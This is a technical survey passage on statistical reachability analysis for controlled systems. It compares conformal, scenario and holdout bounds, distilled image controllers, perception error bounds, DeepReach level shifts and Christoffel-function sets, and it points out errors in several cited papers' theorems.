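The training-conditional rule is the better default when someone will compute a region once and then rely on it. With a thousand or more calibration trajectories, it enlarges the region only slightly at ε = 0.05.

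### What more trajectories can and cannot improve

As L grows, q settles at the true 1 − ε quantile of the scores. That quantile depends on the noise, the surrogate and the choice of score, so no amount of calibration data can lower it. What shrinks is the variation of q from one draw to the next, whose standard deviation is about

√(ε(1 − ε)/L) / f,

where f is the probability density of the scores at the quantile.

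If the score is the absolute value of a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, the 95% quantile is 1.96 and f is 0.117. The threshold then varies by about 0.19 at L = 100 and by 0.019 at L = 10,000. More data makes the threshold more stable, but it still converges to 1.96. Lowering that value requires a better surrogate or a score that suits the errors better.

With a small calibration set, the threshold exceeds the true quantile by more when the scores have heavy tails, because the density f is low where scores are spread out and the highest scores can be extreme. The table compares the Gaussian error with a Student-t error that has three degrees of freedom. It gives the median threshold under the training-conditional rule for ε = η = 0.05, with the excess over the true quantile in brackets.

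| L | Gaussian error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.52 (29%) | 5.53 (74%) |
| 100 | 2.39 (22%) | 4.85 (52%) |
| 1,000 | 2.07 (6%) | 3.53 (11%) |
| 5,000 | 2.01 (2%) | 3.32 (4%) |
| True quantile | 1.96 | 3.18 |

The median understates the risk of an unlucky draw. In 5% of draws, the largest of 59 scores exceeds 3.3 for the Gaussian error and 13.5, more than four times the true quantile, for the Student-t error. If the top few scores are far apart, an engineer should simulate more trajectories before accepting a wide region.

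### Scenario and holdout bounds

Two other methods give guarantees with an ε and an η. Scenario optimisation finds the smallest region that contains all but k of the sampled trajectories. The holdout method counts how many fresh trajectories leave a finished region and uses that count to derive an upper limit on the region's miss probability. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares both methods with conformal prediction.

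The holdout and conformal methods use the same binomial sum to find different quantities. The conformal method uses the data to find a region for an ε the engineer chooses, whereas the holdout method uses the data to find ε for a fixed region. For example, if none of 59 fresh trajectories leaves a region, its miss probability is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

Suppose an engineer lowers ε until the inflated flowpipe touches the ground, then reports the last ε that kept it clear. The calibration data have now determined ε, so the guarantee for a fixed ε no longer applies. One remedy is to replace η with η/(L + 1), which makes the guarantee hold for all L + 1 possible counts at once. Dietrich and colleagues compared this corrected conformal method with the holdout method on a chaotic oscillator, with η at one in a billion. With 1,500 samples, the certified miss probability was 2.8% for the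 conformal method and 2.3% for the holdout method. With 15,000 samples, it was 0.84% and 0.73%. The difference is modest, but using fresh trajectories and a holdout bound avoids the correction altogether.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show how badly a conformal guarantee can mislead when read as an estimate of risk. Their example uses two calibration trajectories and scores a trajectory 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. At a suitable setting, the conformal set contains all trajectories if both calibration trajectories are unsafe, and only the safe ones otherwise. The theorem guarantees that the set has a miss probability of at most ε in at least a fraction ε² of calibration draws. If the true probability b of an unsafe trajectory is greater than ε, this holds only because both calibration trajectories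 are unsafe in a fraction b² of draws, and the set then contains everything. In all other draws, anyone who concluded from the set that b is at most ε would be wrong. Coppola and Mazo name three 2024 papers on safety verification that misread the guarantee.

Dietrich and colleagues recommend scenario optimisation where a guarantee with an η is required, arguing that it needs fewer samples for an equivalent adjustment. In their experiment with 1,047 samples and ε = 0.05, the conformal method reduced the volume of an initial ellipsoid by 3.2, from about 19.5, while the scenario method reduced it by only 0.2. These reductions need careful comparison because the two thresholds were set for different guarantees. The conformal threshold was marginal and left 51 scores above it, whereas the scenario threshold was meant to hold with η at one in a billion and left only 6.

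When only a single threshold has to be chosen, the scenario condition is B(k) ≤ η, the same as Vovk's rule. Both methods need the same number of samples, and with the exact sum both would leave 15 scores above the threshold. The figure of 6 comes from a simpler, more cautious formula. The experiment therefore shows the difference between a marginal and a training-conditional guarantee, and gives no reason to prefer scenario optimisation for setting q.

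Scenario optimisation can fit a region's shape and certify it on the same data if the optimisation problem is convex, but it needs more trajectories as the number of fitted parameters grows. Fitting all 600 half-widths of the quadcopter's error box this way would take about 64,000 trajectories at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05. If the error scales are fixed beforehand, only one threshold has to be fitted, which takes 299 trajectories.

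### Dividing a fixed budget

The split of trajectories between training and calibration matters when every trajectory is a real test flight or a slow simulation, but much less with a fast simulator. Training the 2023 quadcopter surrogate took about 30 times as long as simulating its calibration set, so doubling that set would have added little to the total time.

More training trajectories reduce the model error, and more calibration trajectories bring the threshold closer to the true quantile. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off for ordinary regression in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*. They derive the split that gives the shortest prediction interval, which depends on how fast the model's error falls with more data and on the shape of the noise distribution near the quantile. They also give a procedure for estimating this split from subsamples.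 *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) bounds the excess volume by separate terms for learning and calibration. The learning term grows with the complexity of the model and is usually larger, so the paper advises giving more data to learning.

Suppose 1,000 trajectories are split between training and calibration, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the model error is Gaussian with variance c divided by the number of training trajectories. For a linear model with 100 coefficients, c is roughly 100. A surrogate with c = 1,000 needs ten times as many training trajectories to reach the same error variance. The table gives the median half-width of the inflation under the training-conditional rule with ε = η = 0.05.

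| Calibration / training trajectories | c = 100 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 / 941 | 2.65 | 3.62 |
| 100 / 900 | 2.52 | 3.48 |
| 200 / 800 | 2.41 | 3.40 |
| 300 / 700 | 2.34 | 3.41 |
| 400 / 600 | 2.32 | 3.51 |
| 500 / 500 | 2.33 | 3.69 |
| 700 / 300 | 2.41 | 4.35 |

The best calibration share is about 40% for the easier surrogate and 20–30% for the harder one, in line with the advice to favour learning. In both columns, any calibration set between 200 and 400 trajectories gives a width within 4% of the best, so a rough choice is good enough. A smaller ε restricts this choice because calibration must first get its minimum number of trajectories, which is 299 of the 1,000 at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05.

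Splitting the trajectories between training and calibration leaves only part of the data for each step. *Cross-conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proposes dividing the data into several folds. Each fold serves once as the calibration set for a surrogate trained on the others, so every trajectory is used for both steps. Vovk tested the method's validity by experiment. For a flowpipe, five folds would mean training five surrogates and computing five surrogate flowpipes. If each surrogate took as long to train as the 2023 quadcopter surrogate, training would take about 12 hours, which is worthwhile only if new trajectories are harder to obtain than computing time.

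## Using a surrogate for the controller alone

When a camera is in the loop, the physics may fit on a few lines while the controller is a large network that reads thousands of pixels. No equation describes how a state of the system turns into an image. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, therefore use a surrogate only for the controller and propagate sets through the known physics. The loop is

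sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, uₖ), uₖ = c(g(sₖ)),

where f is the known physics, g is the unknown camera that turns a state into an image, and c is the image controller. On two of their test systems, c takes a 64 × 64 image and a velocity as input.

### Distilling the image controller

Knowledge distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Geng and colleagues run the image loop from random starts, record the state and the action at each step, and train a network ĉ that returns the action from the state. This requires the true state for every image, for example from extra position sensors in a test facility. The distilled controller ĉ has two layers of 20 neurons, which is small enough for set propagation. The toolbox POLAR encloses its output in a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an error interval.

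The training reduces both the squared error of the actions and the Lipschitz constant of ĉ, because a less sensitive controller gives tighter sets. Each update compares the gradients of the two losses. If their dot product is positive, the update follows the direction halfway between them. Otherwise, it follows the squared-error gradient after removing the part that would change the Lipschitz constant.

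One small network may not imitate the image controller well across the whole initial set, so Geng and colleagues train several, each for one part of the set. If the conformal threshold for a part is too large, they halve that part in every dimension and retrain, which requires a new calibration set each time.

### Inflating the trajectory or the action

Trajectory inflation applies the procedure from the earlier sections with the distilled loop as the surrogate. The score is the largest distance between the states of the two loops at the same step, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in all components, without error scales. So on the mountain car, a benchmark in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way up a hill, position and velocity get the same margin, although position has a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of 0.14.

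Action inflation widens the controller's output instead. The score is the largest difference between the two controllers along a trajectory of the image loop,

R = maxₖ |c(g(sₖ)) − ĉ(sₖ)|.

The reachable sets start from the initial set X₀. Each later set Xₖ₊₁ contains f(s, u) for every state s in Xₖ and every action u within q of ĉ(s).

The construction is valid by induction. Every trajectory starts in X₀. If a trajectory has a score of at most q and sₖ lies in Xₖ, the true action differs from ĉ(sₖ) by at most q. The construction allows that action at sₖ, so sₖ₊₁ lies in Xₖ₊₁. A new trajectory has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − ε, so it stays inside the sets Xₖ at every step with at least that probability.

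The proof, like the pseudo-code of Geng and colleagues, compares both controllers at the same state. Their formal definition instead compares c at the image loop's state with ĉ at the distilled loop's state, and the two states drift apart. Suppose the system is sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + uₖ with ĉ(s) = −0.2s, and at some step the image loop is at 1, the distilled loop is at 0.5, and both apply −0.1. The formal definition gives a difference of zero, but the distilled controller would apply −0.2 at state 1, so the error that matters for the proof is 0.1.

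The formal definition of the inflated set avoids this problem by combining every state in Xₖ with every action in the widened range, whether or not the action corresponds to the state. The resulting set is valid but very loose. In the example, with starts in [−1, 1] and q = 0.1, its half-width after ten steps is 8.8, compared with 0.55 if each action stays paired with its state. Taylor models preserve much of this pairing, so anyone who uses them should compute the score at the same state.

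Even with the pairing, action inflation tends to grow along the horizon, because each step adds a margin of q and the physics carries earlier margins forward. In the example, the loop shrinks old errors by a fifth per step, so the margins add up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Many systems damp errors less. The mountain car's thrust u lies between −1 and 1 and adds 0.0015u to the velocity at each step. If we ignore the slope and the controller's reaction, a constant action error of 0.1 shifts the velocity by 0.009 and the position by 0.27 after 60 steps.

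The flowpipe has to allow for such a constant error, as with the one-step residual in Huang and colleagues' experiments, whereas trajectory inflation adds a smaller margin when the real errors cancel.

### Results on three benchmarks

Geng and colleagues tested both kinds of inflation on an inverted pendulum, the mountain car and a cart that balances a pole. The requirements apply only to the final state. The pendulum's angle must lie between 0 and 0.35 after 30 steps, the car must be at position 0.45 or beyond after 60 steps, and the cart and pole must be within their limits after 20 steps.

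The researchers divided the initial sets into 64 regions for the pendulum, 72 for the mountain car and 625 for the cart pole. Each region got 60 calibration trajectories, so at ε = 0.05 the threshold is the third-largest score. They report 76,800 trajectories for the cart pole, although 625 regions with 60 trajectories each would total 37,500.

For verification, they cut the initial sets into much smaller cells, 40,000 of them for the pendulum. They counted a cell as truly safe if all ten simulations from random starts in it reached the goal. The true positive rate is the share of truly safe cells that the method verifies, and precision is the share of verified cells that are truly safe. The baseline applies conformal prediction to the same data without a distilled controller. Each table entry gives the true positive rate, then the precision.

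| | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal baseline | 65.6%, 99.98% | 46.9%, 99.16% | 67.0%, 100.00% |
| Trajectory inflation, one controller | 46.6%, 98.80% | 72.2%, 96.21% | 72.3%, 99.99% |
| Trajectory inflation, several controllers | 79.4%, 99.85% | 72.1%, 97.93% | 74.5%, 100.00% |
| Action inflation, one controller | 6.0%, 100.00% | 10.5%, 99.99% | 65.5%, 100.00% |
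| Action inflation, several controllers | 40.5%, 99.97% | 26.6%, 100.00% | 72.4%, 100.00% |

Using several distilled controllers (four for the pendulum and the cart pole, ten for the mountain car) helped action inflation most, raising its true positive rate on the pendulum from 6.0% to 40.5%. But it still verified far fewer cells than the baseline on the pendulum and the mountain car. It came close to trajectory inflation only on the cart pole, which has the shortest horizon. This fits the way action errors accumulate over time, though the three systems also differ in other ways.

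On the mountain car, trajectory inflation verified many more cells than the baseline but also wrongly passed more unsafe ones. For every 1,000 truly safe cells, the baseline verified 469 and wrongly passed about 4 unsafe ones. Trajectory inflation with ten controllers verified 721 and wrongly passed about 15. Action inflation with ten controllers verified 266 and passed almost no unsafe cells. Geng and colleagues regard the baseline's high precision as excessive conservatism, since they asked for only 95%, but someone who has to sign off a safety case may well prefer the baseline.

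The mountain car figures for a single controller are also slightly inconsistent. With trajectory inflation, 96.93% of the unsafe cells failed verification, and there were 0.78 safe cells for every unsafe one. These figures and the true positive rate imply a precision of 94.8%, but the reported precision is 96.21%.

Geng and colleagues also tested adding Gaussian noise to the state before generating the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the pendulum's angle and angular velocity lowered the true positive rate for several controllers from 79.4% to 52.7% with trajectory inflation and from 40.5% to 19.2% with action inflation. Precision stayed above 99.9%. Their theory assumes a camera without noise, but the guarantee for one random trajectory also holds with noise if the calibration trajectories include it.

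### What the theorems establish

The rank argument covers one new trajectory from a random start. In their first two theorems, one for each kind of inflation, Geng and colleagues make the stronger claim that the inflated flowpipe contains the trajectories from all starts at once with probability at least 1 − ε. In the appendix, they correctly derive the bound for one random start, then extend it to the whole reachable tube on the grounds that the tube consists of such trajectories. That step is not valid, because a 95% chance of containing each trajectory does not imply a 95% chance of containing all of them.

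Suppose the image controller misreads the scene from 1% of starts and sends the system far outside any flowpipe based on ordinary errors. The threshold is the third-largest of 60 scores, so the flowpipe can cover these trajectories only if at least three of them are in the calibration set. This happens with probability 2.2%, so the flowpipe contains the whole tube with at most that probability. A single random trajectory still stays inside with probability at least 95%.

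The theorems for several controllers have a second gap. Their proofs take the union of the events that each part's tube is contained, which only means that at least one tube is contained, while the claim requires all of them to be. Even if each tube is contained with 95% probability, the union bound guarantees only 80% for four parts and 50% for ten. A single random trajectory needs no such correction, because it starts in only one part and only that part's threshold matters.

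Another theorem states that, with probability at least 95%, the whole verified set is truly safe. The proof relies on the regions being independent, but the probabilities of independent events multiply, and 0.95⁶⁴ is about 4%. The experiments also contradict the theorem. A precision below 100% means that at least one verified cell contains a start from which a simulation missed the goal. This happened in at least seven of the twelve runs with distilled controllers, whereas the theorem allows it in at most 5% of runs.

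Geng and colleagues also take ε = 0.05 to imply a precision of at least 95%. The valid part of the proofs implies only that, on average over calibration draws, at most 5% of all starts are both in a verified cell and unsuccessful. For the pendulum, trajectory inflation with four controllers verified about 29% of the cells, so the guarantee would still hold if 17% of the starts in those cells failed. The measured precision is much better than the 83% this would allow, but it is an empirical result about three systems. It is also somewhat generous, since a cell in which 5% of starts fail passes all ten simulations 60% of the time.

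A small calibration set adds to the problem. By the Beta law, a threshold from 60 trajectories has a 42% chance of covering less than 95%, so we should expect about 27 of the 64 pendulum regions to fall short. With 140 trajectories per region and the largest score as the threshold, an engineer could be 95% confident that all 64 thresholds reach 95% coverage, though this would still cover only most starts in each region, not all of them.

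A bound by Liu and colleagues shows that a 5% miss probability guarantees little that holds for every start, even with assumptions about the dynamics. Suppose the starts are spread evenly over a disc of radius R, and the loop is deterministic and never increases the distance between two trajectories. If the region misses the final state with probability at most 5%, every reachable final state is within 0.45R of the region. If distances can grow tenfold over the horizon, the bound is 4.5R.

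### Bounding the perception error by region

Many image controllers consist of a large perception network, which estimates a few quantities such as position, and a small controller that acts on the estimates. The controller can then stay as it is, and only the perception error needs a statistical bound. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues widen the controller's input by this bound at every step and propagate the result through the controller and the physics. The induction for action inflation still works, with the margin added to the controller's input instead of its output.

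A single bound on perception error has to be large enough for the states where perception is worst, and the flowpipe computation then applies it everywhere. Waite and colleagues instead divide the state space into M regions and give each its own bound. A trajectory's score in region i is its largest perception error there. The region's bound ηᵢ is the conformal threshold for miss probability εᵢ, and the εᵢ sum to ε. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − ε, a new trajectory's perception error stays within the bound for every region it visits, so the trajectory stays inside the flowpipe. Their theorem is about one random trajectory, so it avoids the error in *Bridging Dimensions*.

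More regions mean a smaller εᵢ for each. With 1,500 calibration trajectories and ε = 0.05, a single region would use the 75th-largest score. If ε is split equally among seven regions, each uses its 10th-largest score. The division helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to offset the use of these more extreme scores. Trajectories that never enter a region can count there with a score of zero, which keeps the guarantee and can lower the threshold. Using the maximum score from the earlier section, with one error scale per region, would avoid the union bound.

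A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by recombining the better candidate divisions and changing some boundaries at random. The loss favours small bounds in regions that trajectories visit often and early, because an early margin has more steps to grow. The algorithm used 500 trajectories, separate from the 1,500 that set the thresholds.

The test system was again the mountain car, now with a network that estimates the position from a 400 × 600 image. The controller received the true velocity. Waite and colleagues added a blur that the network had not seen in training, which made the network's errors depend strongly on the car's position. The blur was also in the calibration data, so the guarantee applies. The table gives the largest width of the reachable set over 90 steps at ε = 0.05. The time-based bound uses the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues, with one error bound per time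 step.

| Bound on the perception error | Largest width |
|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 |
| Two optimised regions | 0.456 |
| One bound per time step | 0.225 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |

The position of the boundaries matters as much as their number. With equal regions, the width was 0.230 for four and 0.520 for five.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025), from the same group, extends the method by allowing regions in several dimensions and letting the algorithm choose each εᵢ as well. For the mountain car, the widths summed over all 90 steps were 4.360 with seven regions and equal shares, 21% less than the 5.508 from the best time-based bound. With two regions the sum was 9.845, much worse than with the time-based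 bound. Letting the shares vary changed the sum little with seven regions (4.362) and reduced it to 9.496 with two.

The tighter result took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the time-based bound. A reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into separate branches, one for each error bound, and every branch can split again later.

The second test system in this study was a model racing car that estimates its position in a corridor from 21 laser distance measurements. The two methods performed almost equally on it. The reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 m² with nine regions and 2.469 m² with the best time-based bound. The verified distance from the wall was slightly better with the regional method, at 20.95 cm compared with 19.82 cm. The regional bounds covered 97.5% of test trajectories and the time-based ones 94.6%, so the regional method reached a similar area while covering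 more trajectories than it needed to. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to the union bound.

On the racing car, most branches came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. To limit their number, Geng and colleagues group branches with nearby centres and enclose each group in one larger set. This adds over-approximation, but the guarantee still holds. Allowing 100 branches instead of 300 cut the computing time from 212 to 109 hours and did not change the verified distance from the wall. A limit of 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the distance to 9 cm.

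*Bridging Dimensions* and the regional bounds both avoid modelling the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead trains a surrogate for perception, which produces observations from the state and a random input. The verifier bounds all the observations this surrogate can produce, then the controller's actions, then the next states. The controller needs no distillation, and the reachable sets cover every initial state and every random input in the chosen range. These sets are sound for the surrogate, so they apply to the real camera only as far as the surrogate reproduces its images.

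## Learning the reachable set itself

The surrogates described so far predict trajectories, actions or observations, and a set computation turns these predictions into a region. A surrogate can also represent the region directly, as the set of states where a learned function is above or below some level, and calibration then adjusts that level.

### The value function and the unsafe tube

A flowpipe shows where a system can go from given initial states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward to find the initial states from which no controller can avoid failure within the horizon. These states form the backward reachable tube.

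Let l(s) be a function, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is positive at acceptable states and zero or negative in the failure set. For a controller π, let J_π(s) be the smallest value of l along the trajectory from s. The value function V(s) is the largest J_π(s) that any controller can achieve. Even the best controller fails from states where V(s) ≤ 0, so these states form the tube, and the zero level of V is its boundary.

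Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, approaches it at v metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so V = d − v²/10 if the horizon is long enough. From 10 metres away, a car at 8 m/s stops with 3.6 metres to spare. At 12 m/s, V is −4.4 and the car cannot avoid the crash. The boundary at this distance is 10 m/s.

For most systems, V has no such formula and has to come from a differential equation,

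min{∂V/∂t + maxᵤ ∇V · f(s, u), l − V} = 0,

with V = l at the horizon. Here f gives the rate of change of the state. Along the best trajectory, V stays constant except where it equals l. The best action is the one that moves the state most steeply uphill in V. Solving the equation on a grid with 101 points per coordinate takes about a million points for three state components and 10¹⁸ for nine.

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) instead trains a neural network V̂ to satisfy the equation at sampled states and times. *ConDR* (2026) points out that the usual training loss penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can rate unsafe states as safe.

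### Shifting the level

The network also defines a controller π̂, which picks the action that raises V̂ fastest. If V̂ rates a start as safe, π̂ should be able to keep the system safe from there, and a simulation can check this. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use the contradictions to correct the set. Their shift δ is the highest learned value of any start from which π̂ fails:

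δ = max {V̂(s) : J_π̂(s) ≤ 0}.

Every start with V̂(s) > δ is then safe under π̂ and therefore outside the true tube.

The maximum runs over infinitely many starts, so the method estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw N starts from the whole state space and simulate each one under π̂.
2. Set δ to the highest learned value among the failures.
3. Draw N new starts with V̂ above δ and simulate them. If any fail, return to step 2.

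For example, if the failing starts have learned values of −0.3, 0.05 and 0.2, δ becomes 0.2, and the next batch contains only starts with learned values above 0.2. Once a batch has no failures, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − η. Lin and Bansal used 75,683 starts per batch for ε = 0.001 and η = 10⁻¹⁶. The exact condition, (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ η, requires only 36,823 for the same ε and η.

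Lin and Bansal tested the method on a car that has to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. A fully trained network needed a shift of −0.0016, which slightly enlarged the safe set, while a deliberately under-trained one needed 0.373. The under-trained network's errors were concentrated at certain headings, but the shift removed states at every heading. They then trained another network to predict how badly each starting state would fail, sorted the starting states into ten groups by this prediction, and computed a separate shift for each group. This increased the safe volume by 35%.

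In a system with nine state variables, where three cars avoid each other, a single shift reduced the safe set by 26%. Five of a million new starts from the corrected set failed.

### Allowing some failures

A single failing start with a high learned value can remove much of the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2024), in *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction*, therefore count failures instead of excluding them all:

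1. Choose a level δ and let S be the set of starts with V̂ ≥ δ.
2. Draw L starts from S and simulate each one under π̂.
3. Count the failures, which they call outliers. Let k be their number.
4. Find the smallest ε for which B(k) ≤ η, where B is the binomial sum from the section on calibration trajectories.

At most a fraction ε of S is then unsafe, with confidence 1 − η. In one run, 731 of 3,684,118 starting states failed, or 0.0198%. The certified ε is 0.021% at 90% confidence (η = 0.1) and about 0.027% at η = 10⁻¹⁶.

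Lin and Bansal derive the rule in two ways. The scenario version discards the k failures and finds the smallest number that bounds −J_π̂ for the remaining starts. A theorem on discarded samples gives the binomial condition. The conformal version uses −J_π̂ as the nonconformity score and (k + 1)/(L + 1) as the error rate. The threshold is then the largest score among the safe starts, and the tail of the associated Beta distribution is the same binomial sum. They also prove that the two methods agree in general, because taking the p-th smallest of L scores is the same as discarding the L − p largest and bounding the rest.

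Both derivations need k to be fixed in advance, but here it comes from the simulations. Coppola and Mazo reject the conformal version for this reason, as do Dietrich and colleagues. The computed ε is still valid because the same formula gives the holdout bound (the Clopper-Pearson limit), which allows k to be random but requires S to be fixed before sampling. Lin and Bansal break this condition by comparing several levels before choosing one, but their η is small enough to allow for a correction. If they had chosen a thousand candidate levels in advance, the union bound would raise η only to 10⁻¹³.

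For the three cars, allowing failures raised the certified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space but lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. The share of unsafe starting states may therefore be 26 times as high in the larger set.

When V̂ ranks starting states badly, counting failures cannot fix it, so Lin and Bansal retrain it on simulated values of J_π̂. They give a weight of 1 to errors that overestimate safety and 0.001 to errors that underestimate it. The table shows the safe volume they could certify in 2024 with ε = 0.0001 and η = 10⁻¹⁶.

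| | State components | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

With no-go zones, the original function had too many failures at every level. Retraining the function recovered a useful set without changing the controller, which means that many of the starting states in that set were already safe before retraining.

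### Value functions since 2024

Later networks are much more accurate even before any shift. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) simulate many control sequences from each sampled start, then train the network using both the best result as a label and the differential equation. They apply this method to systems with up to 40 state components and keep the calibration step.

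*Contract2Reach* (2026) compares the method of Feng and colleagues with the original DeepReach on three benchmarks. Of the starts that DeepReach rated safe, 81.4%, 3.7% and 6.6% ended in failure. With Feng and colleagues' method, the rates were 1.4%, 0.14% and 0.25%. Even the lowest is 14 times the 0.01% that Lin and Bansal certified in 2024, so these networks would still need a shift to reach that level.

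Other work trains the function to err on the safe side. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) does this and also shows why simulations should use the learned controller. In a large quadrotor scene, 99.3% of the states that DeepReach rated safe were in the true safe set, but its learned controller collided from 13% of them, so a better controller could have avoided most of these collisions.

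In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) recover some of the volume that a cautious global set excludes. During a simulated drone race, their method places a ball at the nearest point on the set's boundary, simulates trajectories that start inside it, and shrinks the ball until a new batch has no failures. They certify only the final batch and leave the whole loop to future work. A union bound would cover the loop: if each fresh batch wrongly passes with probability at most η, the chance that any of M batches does is at most Mη. The proof for their global set has a more serious gap. It needs bounds on how far nearby trajectories drift apart to hold at all time steps together, but the sample size is only large enough to guarantee them at each step separately.

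*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) gives a deterministic guarantee instead of a probabilistic one. It proves a bound, over the whole domain, on how far the network is from satisfying the differential equation, and uses that bound to derive sound inner and outer approximations of the reachable set.

### Outlining sampled states with a polynomial

A value function requires a failure set and a controller. An engineer who has only a sample of the states reached at a given time can instead use a polynomial to outline the set they came from. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) proposed such a method, and *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, 2023) added calibration.

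For a state x, let v(x) be the list of all products of its components up to degree d. With two components and d = 2, this is (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). The moment matrix M is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the training states, and the nonconformity score is

C(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x).

C(x) is the reciprocal of the Christoffel function. It is low where training states are dense and high where they are sparse. For degree d = 1, C(x) equals 1 plus the square of the ellipsoidal score from the section on nonconformity scores, so the set is an ellipsoid. Higher degrees allow curved outlines, holes and separate pieces.

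The level is the largest score among L fresh states. With confidence 1 − η, the set excludes at most a fraction ε = 1 − η^(1/L) of new states. This guarantee does not depend on the state dimension or the polynomial's degree. The 2021 method used the same states to fit the polynomial and set the level, so its sample bound grows with the number of coefficients. The table compares the sample requirements for ε = η = 0.01.

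| State components | Degree d | Rows in the moment matrix | Samples under the 2021 bound | Calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 66 | 961,000 | 459 |
| 12 | 2 | 91 | 7.6 million | 459 |
| 12 | 4 | 1,820 | 522 million | 459 |
| 12 | 10 | 646,646 | 936 billion | 459 |

The calibrated method also needs at least as many training samples as M has rows, because otherwise M has no inverse. In the last case, M alone would take up 3.3 terabytes. Calibration therefore makes the guarantee independent of the dimension, but the fitting still depends on it.

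The 2021 bound seems to account for the dependence between the polynomial and the samples, although Tebjou and colleagues suspect that it doesn't and is therefore invalid. Bounds of this type hold for all polynomials of the given degree at once, including one fitted to the samples, which is why they require so much data.

Their main test used a reachable set of four separate squares. They measured what fraction of the surrounding area the estimated set wrongly included. The table converts these fractions into the approximate area of the estimated set relative to the true one.

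| | 8,000 training and 2,000 calibration samples | 800 training and 200 calibration samples |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Degree 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Degree 15 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Degree 18 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Local outlier factor | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of samples around a point with the density around its neighbours. It gave the tightest sets here, but the polynomial performed better in tests with corrupted training samples. Tebjou and colleagues also tried full conformal prediction, using the same 1,000 samples for fitting and calibration. At degree 15, the resulting set had 2.4 times the true area, compared with 1.4 times when they split 1,000 samples between the two steps.

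If up to p calibration samples may be corrupted, their method uses the (p + 1)-th largest score as the level. With 500 samples, up to 50 of them corrupted, it guarantees 85% coverage with 98.9% confidence. These outliers are bad data that the set should ignore, whereas the outliers in Lin and Bansal's work are real failures that must count against the set.

The method estimates the reachable set at a single time. To estimate a flowpipe, an engineer could fit one polynomial per time step and calibrate them jointly, using the maximum score across steps.

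### Level shifts and trajectory inflation compared

Shifting the level by δ moves the boundary by roughly δ divided by the slope of the learned function. In the braking example, a shift of 1 lowers the permitted speed from 10 to 9.5 m/s at a distance of 10 metres, but from 4.5 to 3.2 m/s at 2 metres. A learned function can also have flat areas that the true one lacks, where even a small shift removes many safe states. Shifting the level of a Christoffel polynomial has the same effect. By contrast, trajectory inflation adds the same error set to every point of the surrogate flowpipe.

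However, the error set has to cover every component at every step, which means 600 numbers for the quadcopter. The shift depends on one number per trajectory, its closest approach to failure, and accounts only for errors that overestimate safety. The shift can therefore be tighter for a single requirement, although neither Lin and Bansal nor Tebjou and colleagues compare their sets with an inflated flowpipe.

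*Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (2024) combines a learned set with a uniform margin. A network predicts spheres that enclose a robot's joints as it moves, and calibration adds a constant to each joint's radius. The paper's guarantee multiplies the joints' coverage probabilities, but calibrating each joint separately is not enough to justify this. The union bound is always valid and only slightly lower here. For eight spheres with 99% coverage each, it gives an overall coverage of 92.0% instead of 92.3%.

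The methods also need different knowledge of the dynamics:

| | Result | Needed for training | Needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory inflation | Where trajectories from a given initial set go | Simulated or recorded trajectories | New trajectories |
| DeepReach with a level shift | Starts from which the learned controller avoids failure | The equations f and the failure set | Simulations under the learned controller |
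| Christoffel set | States reached at one time | Sampled states | New sampled states |

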